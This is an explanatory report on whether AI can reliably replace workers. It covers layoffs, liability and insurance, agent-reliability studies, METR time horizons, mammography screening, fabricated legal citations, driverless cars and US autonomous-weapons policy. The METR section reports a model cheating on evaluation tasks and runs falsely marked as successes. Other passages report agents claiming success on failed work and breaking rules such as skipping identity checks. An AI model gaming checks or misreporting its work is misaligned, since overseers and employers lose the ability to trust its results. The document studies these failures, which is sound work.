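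CFi.CN names Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that announced large job cuts because of AI in 2026, and mentions no reversal at any of them. Marcus notes that some observers saw Block's layoffs as an attempt to win back investors after its share price collapsed, and that AI can be a "fig leaf" for earlier overhiring. If that is what happened, Block has no reason to rehire even if its AI performs worse than expected, because it wanted fewer staff anyway.

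The newest plans will take years to judge. In November 2026 the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply staff by 20–30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. CFi.CN links that plan to automation and says the insurer Allstate is also planning cuts as it adopts AI. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's announced cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, which suggests that a few large announcements drive the monthly total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm behind the Challenger report, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, are now citing AI.

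### Whether bad replacement corrects itself

Some employers have corrected the kind of mistake Doctorow describes. Klarna, the Commonwealth Bank and Ford all noticed that their AI was falling short and brought people in. But each company bore much of the cost itself. The bank had to answer the extra calls, and Ford paid for the recalls. A hospital that bears 1% of the loss from a wrong discharge gets no such signal, since its own accounts improve when it drops the doctor. The reversals are therefore good evidence that employers correct mistakes that hurt them, but little evidence that they correct mistakes that hurt someone else.

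Employers may also correct the mistake late or only in part. Some of the people they want back will have moved on, and in SHL's survey 8% of those asked to return said they would not go back on any terms.

Customers can punish bad service by leaving, but only if they can recognise it and have somewhere better to go. A shopper soon knows when a chatbot is useless, but a patient may never learn that a human radiologist would have found the tumour. If every bank replaces its staff with AI at once, changing banks doesn't help. Governments face even less pressure. In an earlier post, *AI can't do your job* (2025), Doctorow worries most about AI that helps decide who gets food stamps, a visa or parole, and none of those applicants can turn to another government instead. People hit by a weapon by mistake have even less say over the army that uses it.

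Courts can make a firm pay for what its AI does. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

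The principle matters more than the sum, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and few people would sue over the 650 dollars that Moffatt lost. If one misled customer in a hundred sued and won, each wrong answer would cost the airline about eight dollars, a little over 1% of the customer's loss. Lawsuits work better when one victim loses a great deal and can prove why. Patients sent home from the hospital too early may have lost a great deal, but they have to show that the decision was wrong and not just unlucky.

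Insurers are supposed to add to the deterrent effect of lawsuits by charging careless firms more. For now, many would rather exclude AI damage from their policies. A firm without that coverage has to pay any damages itself, which should make it more careful, unless it is so small that it would go bankrupt instead of paying.

Even if an insurer prices AI's risks accurately, a hospital may still choose not to have anyone check the AI's work. Suppose the hospital bears 1% of the loss from errors, and the insurer expects to pay out $25 per patient when nobody checks the AI and $5 when a good checker does. The insurer can offer a discount of up to $20 for checking, but checking costs the hospital $30. The discount is too small because the premium reflects only the damage the hospital is likely to be held liable for and leaves out the losses patients bear. A fine of slightly more than $10 for each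 unchecked discharge would make it cheaper for the hospital to use a checker, and the total gain, including to patients, would be about $1,970 per patient.

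## How reliable AI agents are and how fast they are improving

The calculations about invoices and hospital discharges assumed that AI is wrong 5% of the time. A real agent has no single error rate, because it may handle a request correctly today and fail the identical request tomorrow. The most detailed attempt to measure this is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton group that also includes Narayanan. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

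### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings or pays refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

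Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made the agents' tools time out or return errors, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for any rules the agent had broken.

They scored four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

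- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same request again.
- Robustness is whether it copes when the wording changes or a tool fails.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is less confident about the tasks it gets wrong.
- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. An airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check has completed the task and broken a rule.

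The most important part of the consistency score works as follows. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall result is the average across all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. A 90% success rate gives 0.64, 80% gives 0.36 and 50% gives 0. (With only five attempts the measured score comes out a little high, at about 0.71 on average for a true rate of 90%.)

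Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks correctly. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, so it scores 1 for consistency. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task, so it scores 0.04. An employer could give the first agent the 60 tasks it solves and leave the rest to people, but someone would have to check all of the second agent's work.

### What improved and what did not

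Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate gain in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, estimate their own success rates more accurately. Newer models also break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Based on the study's charts, Arachne's June 2026 essay *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that GPT-5.5 committed a medium- or high-severity violation on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

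An agent's confidence is more useful if it shows which answers are likely to be wrong, not only how often the agent is wrong overall. An employer who wants people to check only the doubtful cases, as Chatrath and colleagues proposed, needs an agent that is less confident when it is wrong. On GAIA, newer models were no better at this than older ones, and some were worse. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was so uninformative that checking random cases would have worked about as well. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

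The small rise in the overall score is weaker evidence than it looks. The score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. Only a ninth of it depends on whether the agent reaches the same result each time. Another ninth depends on whether the agent takes similar steps in a similar order, and another on whether it costs the same each time. The last two matter little to an employer who only wants invoices coded correctly.

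A further two ninths measure how well agents cope with tool failures and changed formats, and most models were already near the maximum on both. The tool-failure test was also fairly gentle. It disrupted 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the testing software retried each one up to three times, leaving a lasting fault in only about 2% of calls.

The study also deliberately separates reliability from accuracy, but an employer cares about both. An agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 90% makes a quarter as many mistakes, even if the remaining ones are just as erratic. That reduction matters more than the consistency score when an employer is choosing between a clerk and an AI. Consistency and predictability matter most for deciding how much of the AI's work people have to check.

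Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they ran each set with only one agent setup (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). A different setup might produce different results. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) compared two complete agent systems on the same 100 tasks. One fully completed 31% and the other 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a smaller test of 23 tasks, both fully completed 26%, but one at least partly completed 43% and the other 26%.

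The models in the study are also no longer the best available, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Those two models lead Epoch's index of AI capability, so even a highly capable model can still fall short of what an employer needs. But Hong's test doesn't measure consistency or robustness, so it can't show whether either has improved.

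### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI agents, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

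The GPT-5 horizons in the table come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and METR calculated them with an older set of tasks. The other models' horizons come from METR's data file, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 |
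| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

Mythos Preview is the latest model with estimates for both its 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the 80% horizon from 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

A horizon of 17 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 17 hours, though agents usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the agents to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, on well-specified tasks that a computer can score, so a 17-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do two days of anyone's job. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

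The 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days. The 80% horizon is several times shorter but has been growing at about the same rate. A ratio of 5.6 between the two is about two and a half doublings, so agents can do a task 80% of the time roughly ten or eleven months after earlier agents could do it 50% of the time. The lag may sometimes be shorter. In the table, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in April 2026 was longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon eight months earlier.

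An employer would usually want more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. If the trend continued and the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2028.

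The same assumptions imply that the error rate on a task of fixed length halves about every five months. The earlier weapons example used a halving time of one year, so a tenfold improvement would take more than three years. At METR's pace it would take about a year and a half. That would leave Amodei a much shorter period in which AI can safely be given office work but not weapons.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this extrapolation. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If a model keeps failing some kinds of task every time, its success rate may stop well short of 99%. The trend is also based on software work, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between fields.

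Measuring the newest models has become difficult too. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR found that at least 16% of the runs its software had marked as successes were illegitimate. These failures are more worrying than ordinary ones because an employer who relied on an automatic check would have accepted the work.

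METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

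METR's evaluations of individual models show a similar pattern. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. In November, METR (2026) judged that the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

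### Why small error rates add up

Agents often take far more than the ten steps considered earlier. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 90% of the time. To finish 99 out of 100 such 100-step jobs without a mistake, it could fail at only about one step in 10,000.

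Real agents can do better than this because they catch and fix mistakes. A programming agent runs its code, sees an error message and tries again. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per step is effectively 99.9%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The system that solved the million-step puzzle similarly used voting to catch mistakes.

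An agent has to notice that something is wrong before it can fix it, and agents are not always good at this. Arachne describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, a benchmark that hides or contradicts information the agent needs, so the agent must notice the problem and ask a simulated user. With complete information, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask, they solved only 4–24%. GPT-5.5 later reached about 29%.

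The chance of success at each step may also fall as a job goes on. In LOCA-Bench, which Arachne also describes, agents search through growing amounts of material. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material (a token is a word or part of one), but only 15% with 256,000.

An agent with a given error rate per step completes more jobs when its errors cluster in a few of them. Suppose an agent misunderstands one 100-step job in 100, gets every step of it wrong, and does the other 99 jobs perfectly. It is still right at 99% of steps, but it completes 99% of its jobs, instead of the 37% it would complete if each step had an independent 1% chance of error.

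But clustered mistakes are harder to fix. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of failing each attempt, and a reliable check catches each failure, three attempts cut the failure rate to 0.1%. Retrying, like voting, doesn't help with a mistake that the agent makes every time. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that in routine business tasks, retries produced the same wrong answer, models from rival companies failed the same tasks in the same way, and agents still reported success. This company blog post deserves less weight than the Princeton study, but it fits what Kim and colleagues found about models' shared mistakes.

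Comparing success on one attempt with success on every attempt shows whether an agent fails at random or keeps failing at the same tasks. According to Arachne, GPT-5.5 solved about 37% of the tasks in a banking version of τ-bench on a single attempt, and about 21% on all four attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 37% chance of success, the model would have solved only about 2% of the tasks all four times. So it could do some tasks dependably and failed repeatedly at others.

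On TaxBench, a set of tax tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro solved about 78% of tasks on a single attempt and 29% on all five attempts. The second figure is almost exactly what we would expect if every attempt had an independent 78% chance of success, since 0.78⁵ is 0.29. Either the model was erratic on nearly every task, or TaxBench's makers calculated the second figure from the first. If the model was that erratic, a tax firm could not identify a set of tasks that was safe to give it.

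### Why a low failure rate is hard to prove

An employer also has to know that an agent is reliable, and a good test result may be luck. An agent that fails a share f of the time has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. That chance falls to 5% after about 3/f trials, so a tester who has seen no failures by then can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below f. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

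Good agents would often fail this test. An agent that makes one mistake in 20,000 trials errs half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. To pass nine times in ten, it would need an error rate of about one in 285,000.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't provide independent evidence. The Princeton study used 26 airline tasks with five attempts at each, for a total of 130 runs. If an agent had succeeded in every run, and the runs had been independent, its failure rate could still have been as high as 2.3%. If success depended entirely on the task, the runs would amount to only 26 trials, and the failure rate could have been as high as 11%.

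Collecting 30,000 trials is much harder in some jobs than in others. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a day could do it in three days, though someone would have to know the correct code for each invoice. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would need 600 days. An army has no comparable supply of test cases and may never find out whether some of its decisions were right.

The trials also have to resemble the real work. Classical reliability engineering assumes that failures, the demands on a system and its operating conditions are all well defined. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is well defined for AI agents, which may encounter any web page or instruction. A new model version may also behave differently, which makes the old trials less informative.

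Aviation has a much stricter standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Manufacturers instead analyse how each part can fail, test flight software in detail, and add backups. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

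AI companies can't easily copy this approach. Nobody can list the ways a language model might fail, as an engineer can for a hydraulic pump, and models that share their mistakes can't serve as independent backups for one another. The target also covers only catastrophes, so it would be unfair to apply it to every mistake an office agent makes.

People don't have to provide this kind of proof either. A hospital relies on training, supervision and long experience of how doctors go wrong, rather than making a new doctor discharge 30,000 patients in a trial. AI agents have no such history and their mistakes are less familiar, so testers have to rely more on statistics.

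### Whether reliability follows from capability

Both of Amodei's predictions depend on whether more capable models will also become more reliable without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfect agent would be reliable, since an agent that is always right is also consistent and can be justifiably certain of its answers. But they argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep inventing harder ones. As long as agents make mistakes, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways.

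A more modest version of the argument is that as agents become more capable, they become reliable, though not necessarily perfect, at tasks they used to do erratically. METR's time horizons support this, because the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

The flat consistency scores don't refute it. A task scores 1 if the agent always fails it or always solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. As an agent improves, its score on a task it never solved falls from 1 to 0, then returns to 1 once it always solves the task. Easier tasks leave the erratic stage while harder ones enter it, so the average can stay flat even as the agent does more tasks dependably. The Princeton data only partly fit this explanation. Rabanser and colleagues thought GAIA's medium-difficulty tasks might be the most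 erratic, but for most models consistency steadily rose or fell as the tasks got harder.

The best evidence on the other side is that the dimensions of reliability improved at different speeds. On GAIA, agents became more accurate but no better at recognising their own mistakes, as they should have if capability alone produced reliability. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies trained their models for accurate confidence and safe behaviour but not for the other dimensions, although the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

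Arachne goes further and doubts that AI will replace most white-collar workers in the foreseeable future. The essay notes that the effective computing power available for AI grew about 10,000-fold in four years, yet no model reached 90% on any of ten recent benchmarks of realistic work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, and such a list would leave out any benchmark that models had mastered. The essay's pessimism was also partly due to the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

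More computing power might also make agents more reliable, by letting them check their work repeatedly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", but he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could produce one. The million-step puzzle is the closest thing to a test of Cotra's idea, and there the extra computing worked. But every move in the puzzle has one correct answer, whereas an agent planning a wedding can check three times that a venue is free and still choose one the couple dislikes.

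Arachne's most persuasive point is that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, which would explain the uneven results in METR's November update.

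If that is right, AI agents should become reliable soonest at office work that can be checked quickly, such as reconciling accounts, which can be checked by comparing totals. They should take longer to become reliable at business strategies that take years to succeed or fail. Choosing targets in a war would be among the hardest cases, because evidence that a strike hit the wrong person may arrive months later or never, which leaves little to train on.

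## What keeps people in charge in medicine, law, driving and war

Poor feedback is one reason to keep people in charge of choosing targets in war, but high-stakes fields differ greatly in how much they let AI decide. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities even though a mistake can kill someone, while a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without checking it risks a fine.

The reasons for these differences matter to both of Amodei's claims. If people stay in charge only because AI makes too many mistakes, they will lose that role as AI improves, and his objection about reliability will no longer apply. Other reasons could last longer. The law may require a licensed professional, or a hospital may need someone who can be held liable. People affected by a decision may also have a right to a decision-maker who can explain it and answer for it.

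### Reading mammograms

The best evidence from medicine comes from Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, so at least one radiologist read every scan.

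| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because some of these are cancers that radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues aimed only to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and they did.

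The size of the benefit from finding more cancers is uncertain. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the AI group in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

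AI also reduced radiologists' workload. Interim results from 2023 showed a 44% cut in the number of readings, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is an average of just over one reading per woman instead of two. At that rate, radiologists could screen about 79% more women in the same time.

These results are much better than one would expect from the experiments on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made many of the suggestions in their mammogram experiment wrong, whereas the Swedish software was good enough for radiologists to benefit from it. Checking can work well when the AI is rarely wrong and the checker is a specialist.

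### Whether accuracy still requires a radiologist

The Swedish trial didn't test AI without radiologists, but other studies suggest that AI's average accuracy is no longer the main obstacle. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists when it read mammograms by itself.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. It also raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than that radiologist did. In a simulation, using the AI in place of the second radiologist cut reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%.

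The same researchers then ran the system at 12 working sites without letting it affect patients' care. The incoming scans differed from those used to set its alarm threshold, so the threshold needed adjusting. A hospital relying on the earlier accuracy figures could have missed this. One reason to keep a radiologist is therefore to notice when the AI's error rate changes, a concern about predictability rather than average accuracy.

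Rules also keep radiologists involved. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists to read each scan. Under such a rule, a hospital can't replace the second radiologist with AI, even if it would do better.

Regulators allow AI to diagnose alone in some narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic can use its result without an eye specialist interpreting the images. A positive result sends the patient to a specialist, and a negative one means another test in 12 months. This follow-up limits the harm from errors, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and a missed case often gets another chance of detection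 before the patient loses sight.

### What happened to radiologists' jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years, and that people should stop training new radiologists. His prediction about accuracy has partly come true for mammograms, but radiologists are still in demand. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

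Demand explains much of this. An ageing population needs more scans than the available radiologists can read, so hospitals can use AI to shorten the queue instead of dismissing staff. AI may also save less time in practice than in trials. Radiologist Andrew Moriarity, interviewed by Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, compared AI in medicine to the early self-driving cars that needed twice as many people as a normal car. "We're much closer to 2010 for healthcare AI than we are to 2026," he said.

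Radiology shows that AI can match professionals at a central task for years without reducing their number. It doesn't prove that AI won't take office jobs, though people often cite it as proof. Radiologists have a legally protected licence, demand for their work grows every year, and their mistakes have serious consequences. A payroll clerk may have none of these protections.

### Lawyers and invented citations

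Lawyers have more reason than radiologists to complain about AI's errors. In the best-known test, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 questions in 2024. Depending on the tool, 17% to 34% of the answers were wrong or cited a source that did not support them. The companies had advertised the tools as safer than general chatbots because the tools searched legal databases before answering.

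Those figures are out of date, and newer models are better. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialist tools with practising lawyers on legal research questions, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers. But fabricated cases still appear. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 over eight fake citations. According to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026), they came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools".

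Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving AI fabrications. By spring 2026 it contained 1,332 cases, according to Jezebel's *You Might Want to Check That Your Lawyer Isn’t Submitting AI Slop*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. The cases show that some lawyers still skip a check that takes a few minutes per citation, but the counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed.

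Penalties for AI hallucinations in court filings vary widely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which made the problem famous in 2023, two lawyers and their firm paid $5,000. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a judge dismissed the claims and ordered two lawyers to pay $110,204, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*. Of that, $15,500 was a penalty and the rest covered the other side's legal fees. The judge, Mark Clarke, called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", the ABA Journal reports.

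A small fine alone may not give lawyers enough reason to check citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs five minutes to check each one. Checking costs $500. If one unchecked brief in 20 contains a fabrication and the court notices half of them, a $5,000 fine adds only $125 to the expected cost of filing without checking. The fine would have to reach $20,000 to match the cost of checking. A $110,204 penalty adds about $2,755. Lawyers also risk their reputations and licences, so their incentive to check is stronger than the fine alone.

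Judges have not responded to these cases by banning AI. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in New York, ended a case as a sanction after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations. According to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026), she said she did not oppose using AI for research and writing, but objected to the lawyer's refusal to verify the results. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State Bar Association, explains that a lawyer's duty of competence includes understanding the technology's risks as well as its benefits.

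This duty would remain even if the tools became much more accurate. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, no matter who or what helped write it. A court can fine or suspend that lawyer, but penalties don't deter a program. The court could fine the company that made the program, and if companies accepted that liability, the argument for a human signature would be weaker. At present the liability falls on the lawyer and usually not on the software company.

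Even if a program could predict perfectly how a good judge would rule, the losing side could still reasonably want a person to hear its arguments, give reasons and be open to criticism. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act says that in courts, final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". That is a claim about legitimacy, and evidence that AI judges made fewer mistakes would not refute it. But legitimacy is a much stronger reason to keep human judges than to keep the people who research cases for them.

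### Driverless cars

Driving is the clearest example of AI making high-stakes decisions alone. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. Its cars are classed as Level 4, meaning they do all the driving under certain conditions without a person supervising.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, from 2025, appears to be the most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, 92% fewer involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. TechSpot points out that Waymo produced the earlier peer-reviewed studies, so independent work deserves particular attention.

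In an independent study published in July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, compared crashes by Waymo's driverless cars with crashes by human drivers. Companies with driverless cars had to report even minor scrapes, while people often don't report a crash to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, where human drivers would have had about 200.

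Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to count, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo volunteered its mileage.

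Waymo's own figures, which cover about 271 million miles through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of about 58. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over that distance.

Several features of driving made this possible. The task is narrow, since the car has to reach an address without hitting anything, and Waymo chooses the streets and conditions. Each mile is another test. Crashes are usually obvious, and police records show how often people have them, so engineers could measure their progress against human drivers. When the software can't handle a situation, the car can often slow down or stop, but a company's AI agent may have no equally safe option.

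Waymo's slow pace also mattered. The company took 11 years to go from starting the project to serving the public in one city, and then added cities gradually. Its cars fit Narayanan's rule about general-purpose agents because they work unsupervised where the stakes are high, but only drive.

Once driving automation is good enough, removing the driver can also be safer than asking the driver to supervise. A driver who monitors a partly automated car gets bored, and IIHS notes that many people trust such systems too much. Human review works poorly when the reviewer has only a second to react after an hour in which nothing went wrong.

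The company that operates a driverless car is responsible for its decisions, even though nobody in the car is. In October 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Accountability in driving doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It may be enough that regulators can shut the company down and victims can sue it, at least where investigators can establish what happened.

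### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

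Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version, including this phrase. A commander can exercise judgment by approving each target, or by sending a weapon into an area for two hours and letting it choose. The directive lets officials decide which is appropriate for a given weapon.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts it into use. They must verify several things:

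- Testing has shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
- The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks for instructions.
- Operators understand the weapon and know how to switch it off.
- Lawyers have reviewed it.

The directive calls for reliability to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". This is the same principle as setting the required reliability by how much harm an error could do, though the directive gives no maximum error rate. The directive also says that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels, not avoiding all risk by never firing.

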